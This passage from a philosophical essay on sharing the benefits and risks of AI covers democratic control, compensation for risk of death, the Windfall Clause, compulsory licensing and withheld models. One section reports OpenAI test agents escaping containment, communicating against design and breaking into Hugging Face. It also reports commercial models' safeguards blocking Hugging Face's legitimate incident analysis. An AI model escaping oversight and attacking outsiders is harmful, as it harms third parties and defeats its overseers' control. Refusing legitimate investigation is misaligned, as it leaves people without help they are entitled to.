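An obvious objection is that a government too weak to tax a company is probably too weak to take it over. Buying shares gradually, before the company becomes that powerful, might avoid this problem. Furendal accepts that a small elite could abuse state ownership in an undemocratic country. Even a democratic government might regulate a company less strictly once it depended on the dividends. Whether shares held for the public should carry votes is a separate question.

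Furendal adds that the speed of progress should be open to democratic decision. A share of the proceeds can't provide this, since someone who would prefer slower development gets only a larger cheque when it speeds up. Developers may not control the speed either. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies said that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. If so, developers who control deployment still can't really follow their own judgement, because each has to keep up with the others. A public authority that could slow all of them would give them an option they currently lack.

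### A cost that fell on an outsider

People can have a complaint about the risks of an AI system even if they receive a fair share of its benefits. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating with each other even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart.

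Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the tests. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens. A public vote on releases would not have protected it, because the agents were still being evaluated internally.

Money can compensate for most of these costs. If OpenAI paid for the staff time and the specialists, Hugging Face would be roughly as well off as before. A universal share of OpenAI's profits would be a poor substitute, since Hugging Face's staff would get the same few dollars as everyone else while Hugging Face itself bore the costs.

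The aftermath also bears on domination. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a model with publicly available weights on its own machines. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that wide access to technology may limit some people's power to impose their will on others, and this is a modest example. Access that nobody could withdraw did not prevent the break-in, but it let Hugging Face investigate when a right to complain to the commercial providers could not have helped in time.

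Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. METR says that OpenAI later shared more data, which greatly improved the report. The episode weakens the argument from expertise, since capable outsiders could understand the incident once they had access. It also shows how much their access depended on the company they were investigating.

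### Paying for a risk of death

Some people at AI companies think AI could do far more harm than a break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Could a share of the gains compensate people for that risk?

People accept money for small risks of death. A worker who takes $100 for an extra 1-in-100,000 risk is accepting $10 million per expected death. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk to each of eight billion people would cost $10 a person, or $80 billion, which a very successful industry could pay. A 10 percent risk would cost $1 million a person, or $8,000 trillion, around seventy times what the world produces in a year. Poorer people often accept less, but even a tenth of that figure would be about seven years of world output. The true price is probably higher, because people tend to demand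 more for each additional unit of risk as the total grows, and many would not accept a one-in-ten chance of death at any price.

The payment would also have to be made before anyone died, because a company cannot compensate the dead the way it can compensate Hugging Face after a break-in. If everyone died, nobody would be left to receive payment or to sue.

AI might instead offset the risk of death it adds by making people less likely to die of something else. Suppose a release adds a 1 percent risk of death over ten years but halves the risk from disease. A 75-year-old woman whose risk from disease was 30 percent would see her total risk fall to about 16 percent. A child whose risk was 0.4 percent would see it triple to about 1.2 percent. The release would benefit the woman and harm the child, but neither can choose it alone.

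Philosophers disagree about when someone may impose a risk without consent. A consequentialist would allow it if the total expected benefits were large enough, so gains to enough older people could justify the child's loss. A strict theory of rights would forbid imposing any risk on a person who had not accepted it. This would protect the child, but it would also forbid driving and bring back the unanimity problem.

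Contractualists, who ask whether an action can be justified to each person, take a position between these, but they disagree about whether to ask before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a release gives everyone in the world $1,000 and will kill one person in ten million, though nobody knows whom. Contractualists who judge by people's prospects beforehand would permit the release, because it looks like an excellent bargain for each person. Judging by how people's lives turn out seems to forbid it, because about 800 people would die so that others could have $1,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that to them. But that standard also seems to forbid much of ordinary life, such as air travel.

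The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that exposure is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but nearly everyone gains from having roads. A farmer with no internet connection who bears some of the risk from advanced AI and gets nothing in return has no such reason to accept it.

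On this view, sharing the benefits is part of what makes the risk permissible. This gives the Central Claim support it lacked earlier, because a catastrophic risk would fall on the office worker in Denmark and the two-year-old as well as the poor.

But the share is not enough by itself. The system also has to be fair, and somebody has to check that the risk is as small as the developer believes. A developer that estimated the risk, set the compensation and then decided to proceed would be judging a deal in which it had a stake. For small risks, a fair share and independent checks may be an adequate substitute for consent. If the risk is near 10 percent, no plausible share would be adequate, and the case for letting a public authority forbid the system is very strong.

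### Regulation without a veto

Individual patients can't veto a new medicine, but a drug company usually can't sell one until a regulator approves it. AI could likewise be under strict public control without each affected person having a veto. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues say that outsiders can currently ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything, at most AI companies.

Governments can act after an AI system causes harm. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from its risky practices. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied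 that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The state could bring the case without any individual Californian having a veto over deployment. But a lawsuit after the harm is of little use against a catastrophe. To prevent one, a regulator would need the power to stop a system beforehand.

Effective regulation would answer several of the arguments for a say, because it would give citizens some influence over decisions that affect them and limit what developers can do at will. Publishing more information would not achieve this. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) discusses the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, and argues that explaining principles openly is different from having democratic authority to choose them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues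 that people will recognise power over them as rightful only if they have credible representation, reasons they can understand and a review process "with teeth".

Furendal's argument about concentrated power still holds even if regulation is adequate now, because it is about companies that have grown strong enough to defeat regulation. Those who find regulation adequate have to show that it will stay adequate as the companies grow.

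The other argument that survives concerns people abroad. Only about 4 percent of the world's population lives in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. Even if the American government regulated those developers perfectly in its own voters' interests, the other 96 percent would have no vote on the rules. Public ownership would not help them either. Furendal notes that nationalising Silicon Valley's largest companies might empower Americans and leave most of the world without influence. When US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, staff at a foreign hospital could not have voted against Anthropic or the officials responsible.

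Other countries can regulate what developers sell within their borders, but this does not protect them from a system that causes harm from abroad. An international body with a few inspectors who could halt a dangerous system would avoid the unanimity problem and give people abroad some representation. A more modest step would be to let foreigners bring complaints to the regulator in the developer's country. An American regulator would then have to answer a complaint from a farmer in Malawi, for example, though she would still have no vote on the release.

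## Who holds the claim, who owes it and how much is owed

Even if somebody owes the farmer in Malawi a share of the benefits of AI, she still doesn't know whom to ask or what to ask for. To make her claim usable, its drafters would have to settle who holds it, who owes it, what form the benefit takes (its currency), what amount the share is taken from (the share base), and what rate applies. Generous terms on one of these can mean little without generous terms on the others. Half of a developer's profit is nothing in a year without profit, and it comes to 24 times as much per head if the holders are Americans as it does if they are everyone on earth.

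### Citizens, everyone alive, and people not yet born

Existing schemes for sharing wealth are usually limited to one country, state or tribe. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil revenue, typically $1,000 to $2,000. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays each member $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and holds children's shares in trust until they grow up. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova uses both as models for a dividend that would go to people in every country.

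Citizens of the developer's country may have a special claim. American taxpayers, for example, paid for much of the research behind AI, and American courts protect the companies' property. These are good reasons for Americans to get something, perhaps more than Danes. They don't rule out a share for other people, since miners and volunteer editors abroad contributed too, and the arguments from human rights and from risk don't depend on nationality. The American government is best placed to collect the money, but that doesn't determine who should receive it.

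Even if every living person holds a claim, the benefits can be divided in different ways. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, ask whether a global scheme should give every state an equal share or divide the money per person. An equal split of $10 billion among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each about $52 million, which is roughly $5,000 for every person in Tuvalu and less than 4 cents for every person in India. Everyone would get $1.22 if the money were divided per person.

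They also suggest that only adults might hold the claim. Excluding the world's roughly 2.4 billion children would raise the payment to about $1.72 per adult, but a couple with four children would get $3.44 in total instead of $7.32. Holding the children's shares in trust, as the Cherokee do, avoids this reduction.

Future people are harder to include, because nobody can divide a sum by an unknown number of people. A fund can include them by keeping its capital and spending only the earnings. If the $10 billion earned 4 percent a year after inflation, it could pay out $400 million every year indefinitely. That is about 5 cents a year for each person now alive. At that rate, it would take them 25 years to collect the $1.22 each would get if the whole fund were divided now.

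Whether to save AI profits for future people depends partly on how rich those people will be. If AI raises incomes greatly, saving takes from people who are poor now to give to people who will be better off. A child who dies of malaria this year gets nothing from a fund that pays out later. But a developer may earn an enormous profit only once, and people born after that will live with whatever AI has done to jobs and safety. It seems reasonable to spend small sums on people who are poor now and to save part of a very large sum. Future people cannot vote, sue or complain about the decision, so they depend on whoever runs the fund.

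### States first, or everyone directly

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two views of who has the duty. On the institutional view, the duty falls first on states, each of which has strong duties to its own residents. If Malawi's government cannot meet the farmer's claim, the duty passes to richer states and then to anyone else who can help. On this view, a developer in normal times mainly has to pay its taxes and obey the law, but it has to do more once states have failed.

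There is evidence that they have failed. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, states that only five of 31 exceeded that target in 2023. A developer also can't rely on the institutional view while helping to cause the failure. If it moves its profits to a tax haven and the government then can't pay for clinics, the developer has a weak case for being excused on the ground that clinics are the government's job.

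On the interactional view, the duty falls directly on everyone, including companies, whether or not states do their part. But when the duty is to provide help, each party has discretion over how to do so. A developer has to provide a substantial amount of help, but it may choose where, for example in Peru.

On the institutional view, the farmer can take her complaint to her government, but it may have no money. On the interactional view, many parties with money owe something, but each can reply that it has already helped somebody else. An international fund that collected from all of them and had a definite duty to her would solve both problems, which is a good reason to create one.

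The views also leave open what happens when some parties don't pay. Suppose meeting a need costs $100 billion, ten parties each have a fair share of $10 billion, and five refuse to pay. A developer that has paid its $10 billion could say it has done its part. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think there can be a further duty to "pick up the slack", which might mean paying up to $10 billion more. That is hard on the developer, but people still need the help when others don't pay. The five who paid double would have a strong complaint against the five who paid nothing.

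It is also unclear whether developers are the right companies to charge. Suppose a developer loses $5 billion in a year, the firm that sells it chips makes $50 billion, and a bank saves $2 billion by using the model in place of staff. If the duty depends on capacity to help, the chip company owes far more than the developer. Dennis and colleagues therefore count chip suppliers among the companies that could share their proceeds. Yelizarova considers charging users. A large company that automates away much of its workforce would have to pay into a global fund to keep its access to advanced AI. She admits that this relies on AI companies coordinating, and any of them could win customers by not enforcing the charge.

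### Access, cash or public services

OpenAI has proposed that people are owed access to AI. In August 2025 its policy chief wrote in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025) that everyone has a "Right to AI", and compared AI to electricity and clean water. The right would mean that useful, free tools are widely available and keep getting better, and that people can switch providers and take their data with them. It would not include "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems".

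Mushkani and colleagues used the same name that year for a right to shape AI systems. Lehane's version is nearly the opposite, because it gives people a claim to benefits but no say in what the free tools can do. It assigns many of the duties to governments, which would teach people to use AI, open their data sets to developers and speed up planning for data centres. OpenAI would gain from all of these. The company's own duty is mostly to continue its existing free service.

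Free access is still worth a lot to people who could not pay. Dennis and colleagues note that a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, which is at most $1,145. Lower prices for poor countries would help, though people in rich countries might disguise their location online to get them. Prices for a given level of AI ability have been falling, and if that continues, competition may satisfy part of the claim without anyone recognising a duty.

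Dennis and colleagues compare access with two other ways of sharing benefits internationally. One is to share the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and trained staff. This gives countries some technological independence, but each resource is of limited use without the others. For example, a university with a thousand donated chips and no engineers can't do much with them. Sharing the resources, or access to very capable models, can also help people who want to do harm.

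The remaining option is to share financial proceeds. Cash is the most flexible form of benefit, because a person who wants AI can buy it and a person who needs a roof can buy that instead. The size of a cash benefit is also much harder to exaggerate. Suppose a developer gives ten million people free subscriptions. Each subscription has a list price of $240 and costs the developer $50 in computing, and the recipients would have paid $20 on average.

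- At list price, the developer has given $2.4 billion.
- At cost, it has given $500 million.
- At what the recipients would have paid, it has given $200 million.

The last figure is probably too low, since poor people can't pay much even for things that help them greatly. But if the developer owed $2.4 billion, letting it settle the debt for $500 million would be strange. Anyone who accepts access as payment has to say which of these figures counts.

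Cash is less useful when the sums are small, which is an argument for funding public services instead. If 1,000 villagers get $1.22 each, none of them can buy much, but the combined $1,220 might repair the pump on a well. However, somebody has to run public services, and many people don't trust their government to do it.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. It found that 57 percent wanted free public services for their community if AI automated many jobs, and only 10 percent wanted direct cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 percent chose cash sent straight to people, and 9 percent chose government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people like public services but distrust the institutions that provide them, and 56 percent did say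 they distrusted their government. The respondents all had reliable internet access and two thirds were under 35, so we can learn little from the survey about the people who are hardest to reach with AI.

### The payment formula

When a claim is to an equal share of money, the amount is simple to calculate:

payment per person = rate × share base ÷ number of holders

Suppose that in one year a developer earns $100 billion in profit, the total gain to society from its models is $1 trillion, and the rate is 10 percent. The profit is part of the social gain, and the other $900 billion goes to users, businesses and others who benefit.

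| Share base | Total to distribute | Each of 8.2 billion people | Each of 340 million Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of $100 billion | $10 billion | $1.22 | about $29 |
| Social gain of $1 trillion | $100 billion | $12.20 | about $294 |

Extending the claim from Americans to everyone matters more here than changing its base from profit to social gain. The global payments are also very small for such a successful company. To pay everyone $1,000 a year at this rate, AI companies would need $82 trillion in annual profit, about 70 percent of current world output. Equal cash payments to everyone will therefore be modest unless AI makes the world economy much larger or the rate is much higher.

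The arguments for the Central Claim do not give a rate because Gabriel and Kasirzadeh attach no numbers to the factors that affect how much people are owed. Incentives set a rough upper limit, which depends on what investors expect to earn.

Social gain seems the better base for the share in principle, because the claim is to the technology's benefits and most of those never appear in a company's accounts. A student who would have paid $30 a month for a tutor, but uses a free model instead, gains $360 a year while the developer records no revenue from her. But someone would have to estimate gains like hers for billions of people and subtract losses such as those of displaced translators, and developers and claimants would disagree about every step.

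A tenth of the social gain in this example is $100 billion, the developer's whole profit, so at any higher rate the developer would owe more than it made. A claim to a share of the social gain is a claim against everyone who gains, including the student, and collecting it would take something like a general tax.

The student has also had her share already. If each person should gain at least $12.20, she has gained thirty times that. If the only people who have gained nothing so far are the two billion who are not online, bringing them up to $12.20 would cost $24.4 billion, about a quarter of the cost of paying everyone. Counting what people have already gained fits Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's view that ordinary market access can satisfy the claim. It also makes the claim much cheaper to meet, but somebody has to find out who has gained and who hasn't.

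### Paying for a floor

The designers of a floor instead start with what people need and work out the cost from that. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. If those 820 million people fall short by $1 a day on average, bringing them up to $3 would cost about $300 billion a year, even with perfect targeting. The developer's $10 billion would cover 3 percent of that. Giving everyone on earth $3 a day would cost $9 trillion a year.

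The cost of a floor falls as people become richer, even if AI profits are rising. It can also jump in a year when profits are poor, for instance if many people lose their jobs and competition keeps AI cheap. Someone with enough money has to guarantee the difference, and at present only governments could. Anthropic's own proposals work this way, with payments triggered by unemployment regardless of what any developer earns. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that if unemployment went beyond historical peaks, the company would want payments to move gradually toward a universal basic income, with taxes shifting from labour toward consumption, capital gains and the use of AI.

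A fund could combine a floor and a share by taking in a percentage of profits, spending it on the floor first, and dividing anything left over equally. If the fund took in $10 billion, all of it would go to the very poor, while $1 trillion would cover the $300 billion floor and leave about $85 for each person. Yelizarova similarly proposes an income floor that starts with the poorest communities and expands. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 64 percent wanted a fund to begin with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty.

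The office worker in Denmark would receive no money from such a fund for some time, but she would have a kind of insurance, because the floor would support her if she lost her income. Most people who insure their houses never make a claim, but they still benefit from being covered. This protection is better than a payment of $1.22, though it is debatable whether it is enough to count as a material benefit under the Central Claim.

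### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed proposal for sharing AI profits is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues developed at Oxford. A company that signs it makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Signing is voluntary, and the idea is for companies to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of having to pay. A company would owe a percentage of its yearly pre-tax profit, and that percentage rises as the profit grows relative to world output.

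| Part of the company's profit, as a percentage of world output | Portion it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

These are marginal rates, like income tax rates, and O'Keefe and colleagues offer them as an illustration. In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

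If the world then has ten billion people, an equal split gives each of them about $49, and that is from a company more profitable, relative to the world economy, than any O'Keefe and colleagues could find in history. The Clause is meant for an extreme future and would distribute very little otherwise. At today's world output of roughly $115 trillion, the developer with a $100 billion profit would owe nothing, and one with $150 billion would owe $350 million, or 4 cents a person.

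Marginal rates matter because a company should never lose money by earning more. If the 2060 company owed 20 percent of its entire profit as soon as it crossed the 1 percent line, the dollar that took it across would cost it more than $500 billion, so it would avoid earning that dollar. The 1 percent bracket gives the company and the recipients practice with small early payments, which also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

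The Clause does not specify who holds the claim. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three ways to distribute the money. In one, experts make grants to the projects that do the most for human welfare. In another, specialised teams use AI to work on the United Nations' development goals. A farmer might benefit under either of these, but she would have no claim of her own to a payment. The third is a Windfall Trust, a legal trust with all living people as equal beneficiaries. They could hold the trustees to account, as the beneficiaries of a family trust can. Only this version gives each person something like the entitlement in the Central Claim.

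They also think everyone should have some say in how the money is spent, perhaps by electing some of the people who distribute it. This would not give people a say over the AI itself. A related worry came up in the discussion of *A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*. If a company's managers chose the recipients, a chief executive who owns a few percent of the profits might direct half of the total, and so have more reason to race. One reply was that in all the original sketches, the money goes to a body the developer does not control.

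### Why nobody signed

The Clause was supposed to be cheap to sign. In an earlier conference paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) assumed that a company had a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit in 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. Discounting at 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. (The same inputs seem to give closer to $1 billion.) They argued that American law would allow this, since courts judge a company's decision by what it could expect at the time. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005 that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for a company worth $100 million, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

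The same reasoning makes the promise expensive once success looks likely. A developer that gave itself a 20 percent chance of reaching those profits within ten years would face an expected cost of around $380 billion, which its directors would find much harder to defend to shareholders as ordinary corporate giving. So the best time to sign was when few people outside the field took the possibility seriously, but the companies didn't sign then. In May 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether any major AI company would commit to an AI windfall clause by 2025, and the answer turned out to be no.

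OpenAI came closest in spirit when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues report that by early 2025 it was planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors.

Some of the Clause's supporters have since changed their approach. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, took up the idea of a fund in which everyone born on earth would have a share. In *The Windfall Trust* it says the fund would start with the most vulnerable people and build toward an income floor for everyone, and that from late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate organisation. Yelizarova, a founding researcher there, now thinks the original Clause is probably insufficient, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits and so put off reaching the threshold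 indefinitely. She discusses equity stakes, which are harder to evade, and taxes as alternatives.

The organisation, also called the Windfall Trust, has broadened its work accordingly. Its Policy Atlas covers measures from worker retraining to universal basic capital, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's page on the *Windfall Policy Atlas*. Its publication *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* points out that rich countries tax work more heavily than profit. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes and social insurance take an average of 34.9 percent of the cost of employing someone, while the average corporate tax rate is 20.2 percent.

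Suppose a company replaces a worker who cost it $100,000 a year. At those averages, the government collected $34,900 of that in tax. If the whole saving becomes profit, the government collects $20,200. If the company instead pays $60,000 of the saving to a foreign AI developer, only $40,000 is left to tax, and the government collects about $8,100. A poor country could lose revenue this way just as more of its people need help, while the developer's profit is taxable in another country.

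A tax has the great advantage of binding companies that would never have signed a pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues were open to taxation and thought it might be preferable overall. They wanted the Clause as well mainly because governments spend most tax revenue on their own citizens, whereas a private contract can name anyone as a beneficiary. A tax on AI profits would reach the farmer in Malawi only if the countries that collected it agreed to send part of the money abroad, which their record on foreign aid makes doubtful.

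## What is owed when a developer delays or withholds a system

A tax, a pledge or a trust can send money to the farmer in Malawi only if an AI company earns some. A company that builds a powerful system and keeps it off the market may earn nothing from it, and a 10 percent share would then pay the farmer nothing. Infirm had a similar problem in Cohen's example, because a tenth of the harvest was worth little to him if Able grew only enough for himself.

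Whether the farmer then has a complaint depends on the kind of claim she holds. Under a conditional version, a developer owes people a share of the benefits if it deploys the system. Under an unconditional version, the developer has to make sure people benefit, by releasing the system, licensing it to others or providing a substitute. Pogge's resources dividend is conditional, since a government that leaves its oil in the ground owes the poor nothing for it. That is easier to accept for oil than for a medical model, because oil can still be extracted after a twenty-year delay, by which time many of the patients the model could have helped will have died.

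### The forceps and the seat belt

The Chamberlens used their forceps at difficult births for a fee, and hid the instruments in medical bags and under surgical draperies. In the preface to a midwifery textbook that he translated, Hugh Chamberlen told readers that he and three relatives could serve women "with greater Safety than others". Martins points out in *A Grip on the History of Forceps in Medicine* that, to benefit, a woman had to live in London and be able to pay.

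If a developer's own use counts as deployment, the Chamberlens deployed the forceps for more than a century, and even the conditional version applies to them. Suppose they made £1,000 a year from the forceps and owed the public a tenth. They would have paid £100 a year and kept the secret, and women who could not reach them would have gone on dying. Volvo charged other manufacturers no royalties, so it would have owed nothing on them. A rule under which the Chamberlens pay more than Volvo can't be a good measure of who shared the benefits. Basing the share on total social gain would only partly fix this, because the women whom the forceps never reached add nothing to that total.

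The unconditional version gives the verdict most people would expect, which is that the family had to train other practitioners or publish the design. Money was no use to a woman in obstructed labour, who needed forceps and somebody who could use them. Publication eventually worked. After the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn made a similar instrument public in 1723, forceps became part of standard practice within a decade, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. The Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps* gives a more cautious account, in which forceps were common knowledge by the 1730s but took time to come into extensive use.

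The benefits of Volvo's patent were similarly delayed. The German patent office titled its history of the seat belt *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. Permission to copy the belt protected drivers only if other manufacturers fitted it and their customers wore it, and Volvo could not make them do so. A sensible reading of "see that people benefit" is that developers have to remove the obstacles they control and help with the others where they have the resources. It would be unreasonable to require them to guarantee the result.

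### How much choice the developer keeps

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not distinguish the two versions, but their wording is closer to the unconditional one. They write that advanced technologies should be "designed, developed, and distributed in ways that benefit everyone", and a developer makes its design decisions long before it has any proceeds. They want new applications for people markets have served badly, developed with those people. The Central Claim is a claim to benefit from a technology's "invention and use", which suggests that it can begin once the technology exists.

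Their arguments do not all lean the same way. Human rights and beneficence are about whether people get help, so a developer cannot escape them by keeping a useful system in a drawer. The argument from contribution is closer to the conditional version, because it gives people a fair return from a joint effort, and an effort that produces nothing leaves little to return. (Even here there is an exception. A baker who burns the bread still owes the miller for the flour.)

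The unconditional version rules out doing nothing for anyone, but it leaves the developer several ways to comply. Suppose a company has a model that designs antibiotics. It could release the model, or keep it, design the drugs itself and give the designs away. Patients might do equally well either way, so they have no claim to the release itself. The company has fewer options as the substitutes for release get worse. If the model can help only by running in clinics and adjusting treatment every hour, the company has to get it into clinics somehow.

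A benefit claim constrains deployment, though less than a veto would and only in one direction. Someone with an unconditional benefit claim can object that the developer is withholding a system, but the claim gives her no grounds to object that the developer released it too soon.

### Withholding for profit

The Chamberlens once offered to give up the secret. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* describes a petition to the House of Commons found among the family's papers. It lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that the family would disclose its method for a sum of money.

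Asking for payment was not wrong. The Central Claim excludes a right to exclusive benefit but allows inventors a fair return, and Parliament could have met both conditions by buying the secret and publishing it. But relying on a purchase lets the owner refuse every price, or ask for a fortune because lives depend on the secret.

The compulsory licences that the UN committee wants for medicines are a partial solution, because the patent owner cannot refuse them. The main international rules are in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. According to a Boston University report (2025), member states may choose their own grounds for granting such licences as long as they follow the agreement's procedures. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, lists common grounds that include the owner's failure to use the patent in the country, the owner's refusal of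 a reasonable commercial offer, public health, anti-competitive conduct and national emergencies.

IPPT's *Article 31* reproduces the treaty text that sets the conditions. The licence must be non-exclusive, so the owner can keep selling. It must mainly supply the country that grants it, and it can end once the circumstances that led to it have ended and are unlikely to return. The owner must receive "adequate remuneration", which takes account of the licence's economic value.

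Suppose a drug costs $2 to make. Its owner sells 10,000 courses at $100 each in a rich country, for a gross profit of $980,000, and none in a poor one. The poor country licenses a local firm to make the drug. The firm sells a million courses at $3 and pays the owner a 4 percent royalty, or 12 cents a course. The owner receives $120,000 it would not otherwise have earned. But if the cheap courses were resold in the rich country and all 10,000 customers there switched to them, the owner would lose the $980,000. That risk helps explain why owners resist licences even for markets where they sell nothing. Boston University reports that states' first attempts to use such licences met "strident opposition" from industry and rich countries.

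Under compulsory licensing, an official can override the owner's exclusive control by ordering a licence. Patients cannot order one, and they gain no veto. An enforceable duty to share a withheld technology therefore requires someone with authority over the developer, even if the people who benefit have none.

The rule would be harder to apply to AI. Other firms can learn from a patent how to make the invention, so they lack only permission. The Chamberlens kept their forceps secret, so a licence to copy them would have been useless. Developers of leading AI models also protect the weights mainly by keeping them secret. A government could order a developer to hand over the weights, but it could not undo that if the model turned out to be dangerous. Ordering the developer to run the model for outsiders at a regulated price would be safer. The developer would keep its safeguards and get paid,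 but it could no longer choose whom to serve.

### Release in rich markets only

Volvo also released its seat belt gradually, starting with the Nordic markets in 1959. The company's own account, *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, says it made the patent available to all car makers immediately. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places that decision around 1963, when every Volvo had front belts. If the later date is right, drivers elsewhere waited about four years for a design that Volvo could have shared in 1959.

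Releasing a system at home shortly before selling it abroad is easy to defend, since the developer can find faults first. Excluding a country indefinitely because its customers are poor is harder to defend. Under the conditional version, people there could at most claim part of what the developer earned elsewhere. The unconditional version also lets them object to not having the service, but the remedy depends on why they don't have it.

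Suppose a model costs $10 a year to run for each user, and people in a country would pay $15. The developer doesn't offer it there because its computing power earns more in Europe. Under a compulsory licence, a local firm with its own chips could serve these customers, pay the developer $1 for each of them and keep $4. If people could pay only $5, no firm would want the licence unless somebody covered the other $5. Compulsory licensing therefore helps when the developer's refusal is the obstacle, but people who can't afford the running cost need a subsidy or cash.

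The country may also have no firm that could run the model. TRIPS had the same gap for medicines, because it allowed licences mainly for the domestic market, which are little use to a country without a drug factory. Article 31bis, the amendment in the UK government's *Annex to the Protocol Amending the TRIPS Agreement* (2019), addresses this by letting a country with factories license a firm to make medicines for export to an eligible importing country. The patent owner still gets paid. A similar rule for AI would let a data centre in one country serve clinics in another.

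### Use only inside the company

A developer can also gain from a system that outsiders cannot use. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased internal model. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*), and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with versions that a computer can check. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six more papers that OpenAI posted in December, on spaces that are topologically but not smoothly the same as a four-dimensional sphere.

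OpenAI's use of the model this way did not count as deployment under California's definition, so a claim that began with deployment in that sense would have given outsiders nothing. They still got some benefit because anyone can read the proofs for free, which makes publishing what a model produces a real substitute for releasing the model.

Many mathematicians did not think it was good enough. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine scholars hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians to write it. Constantin quotes its warning about "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". If companies do produce results this way, AGMAI wants them to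 publish as soon as possible and pay for the work of understanding the proofs, while mathematicians direct that work.

OpenAI took some of this advice. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promised to fund workshops and conferences, and it published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. But it also said it would keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. Later that month theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a further statement in which AGMAI asked OpenAI to release work it was still holding back and said it wanted "everyone given the same access". AGMAI could only ask, because it has no power to make decisions at any AI company.

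The disagreement is partly about who chooses the problems. A mathematician whose question was not among the 4,000 could not put it to the model, however important it was. OpenAI reports that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Failed attempts used computing power too, but with so little needed per result, the company could probably have accepted problems from outside and run them itself, without giving anyone access to the model. That would have come much closer to sharing the tool's benefit.

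Mathematics is also a favourable case for internal use, because published proofs are useful to other mathematicians and easy to share. Suppose a developer instead uses an unreleased model to write its software and saves $3 billion a year. If it keeps the money as profit, outsiders with a claim on profits receive part of the gain. If it spends the money on training the next model, they receive nothing, and there are no published results for them to use. The unconditional version would still require the developer to provide some benefit, but outsiders may not know that the model exists.

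### Withholding for safety

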